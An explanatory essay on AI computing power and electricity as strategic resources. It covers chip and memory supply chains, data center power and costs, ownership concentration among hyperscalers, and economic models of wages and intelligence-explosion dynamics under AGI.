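# The economics of computing power and energy as strategic resources in an age of advanced AI

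## What AI computing power is made of and why it is scarce

Computing power for artificial intelligence, or "compute" for short, is the capacity of AI chips to do calculations, and by extension the machines that supply it. Developers need it for training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting billions of numbers until the model's outputs fit a vast body of examples or score well on set tasks. Inference runs the model, for users or for other purposes such as making data to train its successor. Both need very large numbers of specialized chips, and the largest sites use as much electricity as a city. Companies and governments now compete to control chips and electricity, much as they once competed for oil fields and steel mills.

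Competition for computing power is sharp because demand for AI can jump within months, while the factories, machines and power connections needed to meet it mostly take more than a year to expand. Some stages of the supply chain also have only one supplier.

### From a chip design to a running machine

Chip production begins with design, and the American company Nvidia designs most AI chips. *Compute is a Strategic Resource* estimates its market share at 80 to 95 percent. The essay, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is undated but cites events of early 2025. Google designs a rival chip, the TPU. A new design takes years, but once it exists it can be used for any number of chips, so design does little to limit output in the short run.

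Manufacturing limits the supply of AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes the chips for both Nvidia and Google, and IAPS estimates that it makes about 90 percent of all leading-edge logic chips, which perform calculations rather than store data. On October 15, 2026, the company confirmed capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion for the year, its highest ever. It also announced another plant for its 3-nanometer chips, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, as Zhang reported from the earnings call in *台积电法说会*. Even a company with TSMC's money and experience therefore needs well over a year to bring a new plant into volume production.

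TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to Park (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*. The supply of AI computing power has grown far faster, partly because each generation of chips is more powerful. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in its *Data Insights* that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but twice as much computing power. AI has also taken over factory space that once served other products. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI, brought in 68 percent of TSMC's third-quarter revenue and smartphones 21 percent, according to Zheng (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高*, so there is not much capacity left for AI to take over.

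TSMC, in turn, can expand only as fast as it gets machines. The Dutch company ASML is the sole maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*), which would be a combined increase of 69 percent. In October 2026 it acknowledged that its planned capacity would not fully meet demand in either year (Evertiq, 2026, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*). By then, customers were eager to secure machines for 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*).

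A processor also needs memory close by, or it spends much of its time waiting for data. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. SK Hynix of South Korea, the world's second-largest memory maker and a supplier to Nvidia, warned in October 2026 that the memory shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The company is spending at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025. Its chief executive still expects 2027 to be the worst year of the shortage, according to a July report (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*).

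The finished chips go into servers, and the servers go into a data center. Epoch AI, which tracks large sites through satellite images and permits, estimates that a data center building begins operating about 150 days after its roof is finished. Getting a site to full size takes longer. The sites in its data took, or are expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power.

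Waiting for electrical equipment causes much of the delay. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, put the average wait for a large transformer in North America at more than two years, and at up to five in bad cases. Large gas turbines take two to three years or more, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest makers, has sold its output through 2028. *The Compute Coalition* estimates that time to power, the industry's term for the interval from a project's approval to its first running chips, averages about 24 months in the United States and 42 in Germany.

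### Counting compute

AI chips differ so much in speed that analysts measure them in H100-equivalents instead of simply counting them. An H100-equivalent figure is the number of Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023, that would match the chips' peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that the roughly 800,000 TPUs Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to 2 million H100s, so each TPU counts as about 2.5 H100s.

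The other unit is power. A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a megawatt (MW) is a thousandth of that. San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Most analysts size a data center by its IT power, the capacity that the computing hardware alone needs. Cooling and electrical losses come on top, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) adds about 20 percent for them at hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon and 40 percent elsewhere. (Hyperscalers are the few companies that own very large fleets of data centers.)

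OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, ran an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in December 2025, with more than 200 MW of capacity, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Epoch AI puts its computing power that month at about 250,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, a gigawatt of such hardware would provide about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and newer chips provide more per gigawatt.

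The ranking of AI data centers can change depending on whether they are measured by power or by computing capacity. The largest by power in November 2026 was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW, ahead of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee at 946 MW and Stargate Abilene at 824 MW. Colossus 2 was the largest by computing capacity, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* noted that month, because its chips do more computing per watt. These are outside estimates. Epoch AI expects its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80 percent of the time, and the gap between New Carlisle and Colossus 2 is much smaller than that.

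Epoch AI estimates that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven. Power is therefore growing about 2.3 times a year and computing capacity about 3.3 times, so the record sites get about 40 percent more computation from each watt every year. Better chips slow the growth in electricity demand but come nowhere near stopping it. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest project Epoch AI tracks, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

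H100-equivalents are also an incomplete measure because they count only peak speed, while inference depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that world capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6 times.

### What a data center costs

IT equipment, chiefly chips and servers, makes up about 80 percent of capital spending in current data centers, according to Bank of America research that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. Land, buildings, cooling and electrical systems make up the rest. The 80 percent figure may be too high, since the brokerage Bernstein puts mechanical and electrical systems alone at close to a third of the total, as Investing.com reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. By either estimate,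 IT equipment accounts for most of the spending, and it costs much the same everywhere in the world.

Hardware also loses its commercial value long before a building does. Epoch AI models a typical one-gigawatt data center owned by an American hyperscaler and converts the purchase price into a yearly cost using a capital recovery factor, r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where r is the cost of capital and n is the years of useful life. The factor is 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for buildings, so each dollar spent on servers costs 24 cents a year, nearly twice as much as a dollar spent on buildings. The total is about $8.5 billion a year.

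The model's inputs also imply an electricity bill of about $590 million a year, or 7 percent of the yearly cost. This is one million kilowatts, times 1.14 for cooling and losses, times an average load of 71 percent, times 8,760 hours, at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling the price of power would therefore raise the yearly cost by 7 percent, whereas if the chips lasted only three years, it would rise from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion.

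The electricity bill is even smaller relative to revenue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that electricity generally costs less than 10 percent of an American AI data center's annual revenue, and less than 5 percent under their baseline assumptions. An owner can pay well over the usual price for power and still make money, but earns nothing from chips without power, so a late connection loses the owner more money than an expensive one.

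### How fast the stock grows, and whether it is short

The world's AI chips totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 and needed over 10 GW of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. If it keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reported in November, it would approach 40 million early in 2027.

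Growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is a doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Demand for AI computing power seems to be growing faster than supply. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that the number of tokens the world can serve grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand for them grows about tenfold, though it cautioned that the two are hard to compare directly. Such a gap cannot last as it stands, because prices rise or users go without.

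Manufacturers provide firmer evidence of scarcity. According to Park, TSMC told investors in October 2026 that demand still exceeds supply after it checks customers' orders against their finances, building progress and available power. It also said that supply will be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter, an 80 percent margin that manufacturers do not earn when buyers can buy elsewhere.

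It is unclear how long the shortage will last, and sellers are not neutral on the question. Ganglani noted that SK Hynix's shares were just over 50 percent below their mid-year peak in late October 2026 because investors feared that AI spending would slow. The Bank of Korea estimated that South Korean exports could fall short of earlier forecasts by as much as $100 billion if American technology companies cut back.

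Accounts of SK Hynix's order book also differ. Schoon (2026), in *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030*, reports that the company is sold out through 2029, while its own earnings presentation, as Ganglani reports it, shows long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. The lower figure is the safer one, and it leaves a good part of the capacity for those years exposed to a fall in demand. The 2026 shortage is real, but the shortage forecast for 2030 depends on current demand continuing.

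### Four tests of a strategic resource

IAPS calls a resource strategic only if it is scarce, controllable, concentrated in a few hands, and highly useful both economically and militarily. It argues that compute now meets this definition, as oil and steelmaking capacity did in the past.

The order books above are better evidence of scarcity than the price increase the essay cites. A flagship Nvidia chip costs three times what one did five years earlier, after inflation, but it also does far more work, so the price per calculation may well have fallen.

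AI computing power is clearly concentrated. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML are near-monopolies. According to IAPS, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent, and a few cloud companies own most of the American share. This concentration makes it possible to control who gets computing power, because chips are physical objects that come through chokepoints, stages of the supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls one can cut others off. The American export controls on China show that a government can use these chokepoints, if imperfectly.

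People disagree about how useful more computing power is. Models have improved as training compute has increased for over a decade, and OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries, according to a report in The Information cited by IAPS. But DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a model called V3 in late 2024 that matched OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 at about a tenth of the training cost. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution argued that scarcity had pushed Chinese firms to use efficient methods that would serve them well once they had their own chips.

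IAPS answers that developers who find a more efficient method spend the savings on larger models and more users, and that companies would be selling their chips if a lack of compute were an advantage. This is a good argument about the lead in AI, but it is a weaker response to the narrower point that any fixed level of ability gets cheaper every year. Control over compute can therefore keep a rival from the frontier for much longer than it can keep the rival from last year's abilities.

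Much of compute's value comes from what people expect it to do in the future. IAPS suggests that as AI agents grow more reliable, it may become possible to convert compute directly into many kinds of mental work. The most extreme expectation is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

Electricity meets the same tests less well. It is useful and can be scarce locally, since a grid may have no room for a new gigawatt for years, but it is hardly scarce worldwide. Almost every country generates its own, so no small group of producers can withhold it from the rest, and a government's control over it largely stops at the border. The United Arab Emirates can order its state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first, but it has no comparable control over other countries' grids.

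Plentiful electricity does not make up for missing chips either. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that China generated nearly two and a half times as much power as the United States in 2024, up from only a third as much in 2000, but still held a far smaller share of the world's AI computing clusters than the United States. On the energy side, the shortage is of sites where a large supply of power is ready now.

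### Where the comparison with oil fails

Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), argues that governments should treat compute as an asset on the order of energy reserves, but compute is harder to store than oil. A country can fill tanks with oil in a good year and burn it in a bad one. Chips in a warehouse lose their value as better ones appear, and operators replace the chips they use every three to six years. Computing time can't be stored, so the hours a chip sits idle are lost.

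An embargo on chips therefore works differently from an embargo on oil. A country cut off from oil eventually runs out of fuel, whereas one cut off from chips can keep using those it has, but its share of the world's compute shrinks. Suppose a country holds 15 percent of the world's compute and can buy no more. With the world total growing by a factor of 2.6 each year, its share falls below 6 percent after one year and to about 2 percent after two. A country that rents its compute from abroad is in a weaker position, since the provider can cut it off in a day.

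Trained models are the closest thing to a stockpile of computing power. Training uses a great deal of compute to produce a file that its owner can keep and copy. But a model that isn't updated soon falls behind its competitors, and running it still takes chips and power. Companies therefore guard their chips, sites with power, and trained models, because they would lose their position without them.

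Phillips-Robins and colleagues see another similarity to oil. A country or bloc that hosts even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI infrastructure, and can credibly take it offline, might gain leverage similar to that of OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. But carrying out that threat would be expensive because chips have short lives. An oil producer that closes its wells keeps the oil, while a host that shuts its data centers for a year loses between a sixth and a third of the working life of the chips, their most expensive component.

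## An economy in which AI can do all the work

The long-run value of chips and electricity depends on how much human work AI can take over. The extreme case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which economists define as AI able to do all economically valuable work. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, models an economy with AGI and an ever-growing stock of compute in *We Won’t be Missed* (2025). In his model, no worker can earn more than it would cost to do the same work with compute. Labor's share of all income also shrinks toward zero, so nearly all income goes to the owners of compute.

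### How the model works

Restrepo treats the economy as a long list of kinds of work. People can do each kind, and once AGI exists, so can computers, at some cost in compute. The amount of any one kind that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labor spent on it, Q is the compute spent on it, and α is the compute it takes to match one person. Before anyone knows how to automate a kind of work, its α is infinite. AGI means that every α has come down to a finite number, though possibly a very large one.

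Total output depends on all the kinds of work, with constant returns to scale, so doubling every kind doubles output. Restrepo also assumes that compute grows without limit, and that markets are competitive, so workers and owners of compute earn exactly what they add to output.

A kind of work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires either its quantity or its price to grow without limit too. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Supplementary work, which Restrepo called accessory work in a July 2025 draft, can stay at a constant quantity while the economy grows, and its price stays within bounds. It may include the arts, hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

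Computers end up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one such job, it would limit growth as compute expanded elsewhere, because the number of people stays constant, and its wage would rise. Eventually the wage would exceed the cost of doing the job with compute, which is assumed to be finite, and firms would switch to compute. Wages in supplementary work may never rise that high, so people may continue to do some of it entirely themselves.

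### The wage ceiling and labor's shrinking share

The same comparison sets a ceiling on wages. A firm that wants an hour of some kind of work can hire a person or rent α units of compute. If a unit of compute adds A to output, its rent is also A, and no firm will pay a person more than A × α. Workers earn the most in whichever job they can do that takes the most compute to replicate, because they save the most compute there. They earn A × α if computers also do that job, and less if only people do it, since firms would automate the job if the wage rose above A × α.

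At that point a person is worth a certain quantity of compute, and the two simply add up. If all work is bottleneck work, output is

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is now the economy's total compute and H is the compute that would replace the whole workforce. Workers receive A × H, so labor's share of income is

H / (Q + H)

H stays constant while Q grows, so the share tends to zero. Supplementary work doesn't change this, because people in those jobs earn less than their equivalent in compute, which makes the fraction above an upper limit.

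As a rough illustration, suppose that one H100 could replace one worker and that the world has 3.6 billion workers. The 15 million H100-equivalents of January 2026 would add less than half a percent to that workforce. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would match the human workforce in under six years. Labor's share of income would then be at most half, and it would fall below 1 percent within another five years. If it took 1,000 H100s to replace a worker, each date would come about seven years later.

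These dates assume both AGI and a decade of uninterrupted growth in chips, so they are not forecasts. But Restrepo's figure for the world's present computing capacity, 10^21 operations per second, is already too low. It is based on a 2023 estimate, and in January 2026 AI chips alone had about 15 times that capacity.

### An illustration at 2026 prices

Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations per second. An H100 performs roughly 10^15. H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), while the median advertised price was $3.53. If the lowest estimate is right and an hour of human work needs one H100 for an hour, the ceiling on the worker's wage would be about $2.74 an hour.

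At the highest estimate, the same hour needs 1,000 H100s and the ceiling is $2,740, which would limit almost nobody's pay. The ceiling is therefore uncertain by a factor of a thousand, and counting a brain's operations may not be the right way to measure a job.

An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws somewhat more than a kilowatt, so electricity accounts for about 10 cents of the $2.74 hourly rent at typical American data center prices. The rest pays for the hardware, the building, staff and the owner's profit. If chips became plentiful, competition would push that part of the rent down, but no owner would run a chip for less than its electricity costs. The cost of electricity would therefore set a minimum price for compute, and so the lowest level to which the wage ceiling could fall.

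That floor could rise, however, because ten cents is what the electricity costs while chips are scarcer than power. Where work needs both computation and energy, Restrepo treats compute as a bundle of the two. In the model, the bundle keeps its value however much of it there is, because there is always more useful work for it to do. If chips became plentiful and power did not, data centers would bid up the price of power, and the income would pass from the owners of chips to the owners of power plants and connected sites.

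Rents on chips can rise too, as they did in 2026. One-year contracts for H100s rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Jeong (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that a separate price series from the trading platform Ornn rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to early September. The H100 dates from 2022 and should have been getting cheaper, but buyers who couldn't get newer chips turned to it.

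The increase would be far larger if an H100 could replace a worker. An employer who pays someone $30 an hour would pay $20 an hour to rent a chip that does the same job. Rents would jump well above $2.74 once such software appeared, and would fall only as factories made more chips. The $2.74 ceiling therefore applies to a world with both AGI and enough chips to keep rents at their October 2026 level.

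### Whether workers end up better off

Restrepo proves that total wages in the AGI economy are at least as high as in an economy with no automation, even though the $2.74 ceiling is far below what most workers in rich countries earn now. In the proof, a small group of workers sets up a zone without AGI and produces as people did before. If they produced more there than they earned outside, moving them would raise total output. That is impossible, because competitive markets already arrange production in the best way. The low ceiling is compatible with this result because prices fall too, as whatever work produces becomes cheap when an hour of any kind of work costs $2.74.

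The proof assumes that compute and labor are the only scarce resources. People in a real zone without AGI would also need land, fuel and metals, and would have to outbid data centers for them. Restrepo concedes the point but replies that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, the total of wages and returns to land and other scarce resources would still rise. But that only helps workers who own some land. Others might struggle to afford housing on $2.74 an hour, even if it bought a lot of software.

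In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". Their main objection is that Restrepo compares full automation with none, whereas the economy would actually move from today's partial automation to full automation, and wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks.

How abruptly wages change during the transition depends on whether chips or know-how is scarce. If chips are scarce, firms automate each task gradually as compute becomes available, and wages change without sudden jumps. If chips are plentiful but know-how is scarce, firms automate a task as soon as someone works out how, and workers with no other task to move to take an immediate pay cut. The chip shortage of 2026 suggests a gradual transition, although Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture because some tasks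 need far more compute than others.

Wages can rise even as labor's share of income falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that labor's share is above the level that would maximize wages in all twelve industrialized countries they studied. They attribute 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the decline in the share. This is useful evidence about the next few steps of automation but much weaker evidence about the final steps, because people still did most of the work in every economy in the data.

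### Work that people want from people

Restrepo's ceiling exists only if every α is finite, which seems doubtful for work that people value because a human does it. Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. For example, few patients would insist on a human therapist if a system matched the best in the world, knew them perfectly, never tired and was available at any hour. Such a system might be too expensive to be practical, but on this view human contact only raises α and does not make it infinite.

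The reply is fairly convincing for therapy and medicine, where patients mostly want to get better, but less convincing for sport. Thompson and colleagues point out that spectators pay in large part for human struggle and achievement, which no amount of compute can supply. They agree that this need not stop growth, because output can expand without limit as long as AI can do enough of the other work.

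A preference for human providers could still change who gets the income. As people grow richer, they spend more of their money on services such as health care, education and entertainment, a shift that Thompson and colleagues note is incompatible with constant returns to scale. If people insisted on human providers for some of those services, wages there could rise along with everyone else's income, and labor would keep a share of the total. The dispute over labor's share is therefore partly about how much people who have nearly everything would still pay for another person's time.

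Several 2026 models change this assumption and get a different result. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), people who can check the work of AI systems are scarce, so their wages can rise. Restrepo could answer that checking is one more kind of work, so the ceiling on wages returns once AI can check AI. Checks that a law or a customer requires a person to make would still be an exception.

In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI's effect on labor's share of income and on wages depends on the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI, which measures how readily firms swap one for the other when their relative prices change. More AI lowers labor's share only if the elasticity is above 1, and raises it if the elasticity is below 1. Wages fall only if the elasticity is above about 3. Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually substitute for people in every task, which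 makes the elasticity within each task infinite. The vanishing labor share follows from that assumption, not from evidence about how firms behave.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews this literature and calls its forecasts of output "radically assumption-sensitive". None of these models overturns Restrepo's result under its own premises, but the result depends mostly on those premises.

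### Materials, algorithms and the owners of compute

Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machines a job requires. But machines need materials, and Thompson and colleagues argue that scarce ones such as rare earth minerals could hold back growth even after AGI. In that case, the owners of the scarce materials would collect income that Restrepo assigns to the owners of compute, and labor would not regain its share.

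Better algorithms could weaken the owners of compute, because they reduce the number of chips a job needs. According to Thompson and colleagues, improvements in algorithms between 2014 and 2023 did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45.

In Restrepo's model, though, this mainly hurts workers. If a job needs half as much compute, the ceiling on its wage falls by half relative to the price of a chip, and each chip can replace twice as many people. Chip owners as a group do well as long as there is more work to automate. Restrepo also assumes that everyone can use the best algorithms for free. A company that kept its algorithms secret could charge for them, so part of the income would go to the owners of trained models.

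Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will keep growing. The performance of ordinary processors per dollar improved by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. AI chips have since improved much faster, but a good part of the recent growth in compute came from higher spending, and spending on chips cannot grow faster than the economy forever. If compute stopped growing, labor would keep the share it had at that point.

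Restrepo suggests that a government could spread the income more widely by paying a universal income, or by treating compute like land or a natural resource and distributing the returns. A few cloud companies already own most of the chips, and Thompson and colleagues warn that by the time AI can do all the work, the shareholders of AI companies might have overwhelming political power, which would make either policy harder to pass.

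### Growth when AI does the science

Restrepo then lets AI do scientific work, which raises the productivity of everything else. New ideas get harder to find as knowledge advances, and a number β measures how quickly. If compute grows at rate g, output grows at

g × (1 + 1/β)

With β at 2 and compute growing 10 percent a year, for example, output would grow 15 percent a year. This is very fast by historical standards, but steady. Restrepo concludes that automated science need not cause explosive growth, since that would require explosive growth in compute.

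That conclusion assumes that the growth of compute is set outside the model. Suppose instead that a constant share of output buys new chips at a constant price. More chips then lead to better technology, more output and still more chips. Under the same equations, growth now accelerates until it becomes infinite at a finite date. In practice, it would accelerate until power, land or some other input ran short. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) analyze loops of this kind in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but expect them to be slower than a loop that runs through software alone.

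In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms behind AI, and the better systems make further improvements faster. Some people expect this loop to accelerate sharply, which they call an intelligence explosion. Restrepo rules out an endless explosion by assuming that each α settles at a final value above zero. How fast α could fall before it settles depends on whether AI researchers can make progress without more chips.

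### Whether chips limit AI research

Running experiments takes compute, so a company with a million automated researchers and no new chips might find most of them waiting in line. But they might also design smaller and better experiments and need fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure which effect is stronger. In their model a company's algorithms, of quality S, improve at the rate

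dS/dt = θ × S^φ × F(K, L)^λ

K is research compute and L is research labor, human or automated. F combines the two into research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ captures whether earlier progress makes further progress easier or harder, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work.

The outcome again depends on an elasticity of substitution, this time between research compute and research labor. If it is below 1, the two are complements, and with a fixed stock of chips even unlimited labor can raise research effort only to a certain level. An explosion then requires φ to be above 1, in which case human researchers could have set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, and an explosion requires only that φ + λ exceed 1. Earlier studies found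 that possible, though the evidence was mixed.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. They compared compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the rental price of chips in 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If companies shift strongly toward compute when it gets relatively cheaper, compute and labor are substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make an explosion on a fixed stock of chips plausible.

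Another version of the estimate used the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its biggest models, since this may be what matters if useful experiments have to get larger as models do. The estimated elasticity then fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would make researchers and frontier-scale experiments nearly perfect complements.

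Both versions draw on the same history, in which compute became much cheaper relative to researchers while wages shrank as a share of research budgets. If compute is measured in raw calculations, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it as it got cheaper, as they would if compute and researchers were substitutes. But models grew so quickly that the price of one frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages, so if compute is measured in experiments, companies spent a growing share on it as it got more expensive, as they would if the two were complements.

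The available data don't show which way of counting is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 percent of research and development compute and final training runs took 10 percent. The size of the ratio would not matter if the ratio had stayed constant, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

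The estimate of 2.58 is also less certain than its standard error suggests. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, the estimate fell to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1 but not statistically distinguishable from it.

If frontier-scale experiments are necessary, the company or country with the most chips keeps its research advantage even after everyone has AI researchers. The same would hold for alignment research done by AI agents, at least where it needs large experiments. If thinking can replace experiments, a developer with a modest stock of chips could pull far ahead by improving its software, and cutting off its supply of new chips might come too late to matter.

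### What the 2026 estimates add

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven others, describes the pair's 2025 findings as inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much more productive research must become with each improvement in AI for progress to sustain itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. By their calculation, a one-point gain has to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

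Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9 percent per point. Anthropic staff reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, whereas in early 2025 the benefit was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's models gained 16 points over that period, so a fourfold increase works out to 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold. But they also think the effect of each point is growing, so an average over the whole period may understate the latest value, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

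Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, comes closer to a yes. In this model, an intelligence explosion requires AI to become able to do more research tasks and to get more research out of each chip. With a fixed number of chips, only greater efficiency can increase the number of automated researchers. AI seems to be taking on new tasks more than fast enough, but efficiency is much closer to the threshold. Each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and an explosion requires at least 2.

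When Tadepalli varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, 49 percent of 200,000 simulations produced an explosion. That share depends on the ranges chosen, so it is not a probability. The model also omits the limit that Whitfill and Wu were trying to measure, because it includes only the compute needed to run automated researchers, not the compute needed for their experiments and training runs.

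Automated researchers are already using a growing share of research compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If the stock of chips is fixed, running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for experiments.

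## Five companies that own most of the world's AI chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If income shifts toward the owners of compute, as it does in Restrepo's model, the shareholders of these five companies stand to receive most of that income. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the chips they use, mainly from hyperscalers, so the companies that own the chips and the companies that build the leading models only partly overlap.

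### How Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates how many each maker sold, mostly from revenue and average prices, and then divides them among the buyers. Nvidia regularly tells investors what share of its data center revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, usually about half. Epoch AI uses analysts' figures to divide that half among those companies. Figures from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, for example, imply that Microsoft accounted for 18 or 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024, or about 21 percent of its data center revenue.

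Epoch AI checks its estimates against the buyers' own accounts. If Meta's share of Nvidia's data center sales had stayed at 11 percent in 2025, Meta would have spent a smaller part of its investment budget on Nvidia chips than the year before. That is hard to believe when Meta was expanding in AI, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of the share to about 13 percent.

Large buyers also get a discount. If hyperscalers make up a share h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, a dollar buys them

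(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

times as many chips as the average price implies. With h at one half and a discount of 5 to 10 percent, that is 3 to 6 percent more chips, so Microsoft's 21 percent of the revenue bought about 22 percent of the chips.

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are easier to attribute, because Epoch AI assigns all of them to the company that designed them. Google is the largest owner because of its TPUs, which made up about 3.7 million of the 5 million H100-equivalents it held at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's whole fleet at roughly a quarter of the world total.

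Epoch AI calculates its error margins by drawing each uncertain input at random many times and reporting the range that contains 90 percent of the results. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a range of 4.25 million to 5.85 million H100-equivalents for Google's fleet and 1.9 million to 2.8 million for Meta's. These ranges don't overlap, so Google's lead over Meta is secure. An error in Nvidia's total sales moves every customer's figure in the same direction, so a ranking can be reliable even when the ranges overlap.

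These ranges do not cover all the uncertainty. Epoch AI has also published a lower figure for the five companies' share, about two-thirds, up from about 60 percent. The estimated share may therefore be off by several percentage points, although both versions show an increase. Epoch AI also attributes chips to whoever controls them, who is not always the legal owner. For instance, outside investors will own part of Meta's planned Hyperion data center, but Epoch AI will count its chips as Meta's.

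The remaining 29 percent is spread among many owners. CoreWeave, which mainly rents out AI chips, was probably the sixth-largest owner, with about 850,000 H100-equivalents. Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips. Dozens of smaller cloud companies own much of the rest, some of them supported by governments that want computing power in their own countries.

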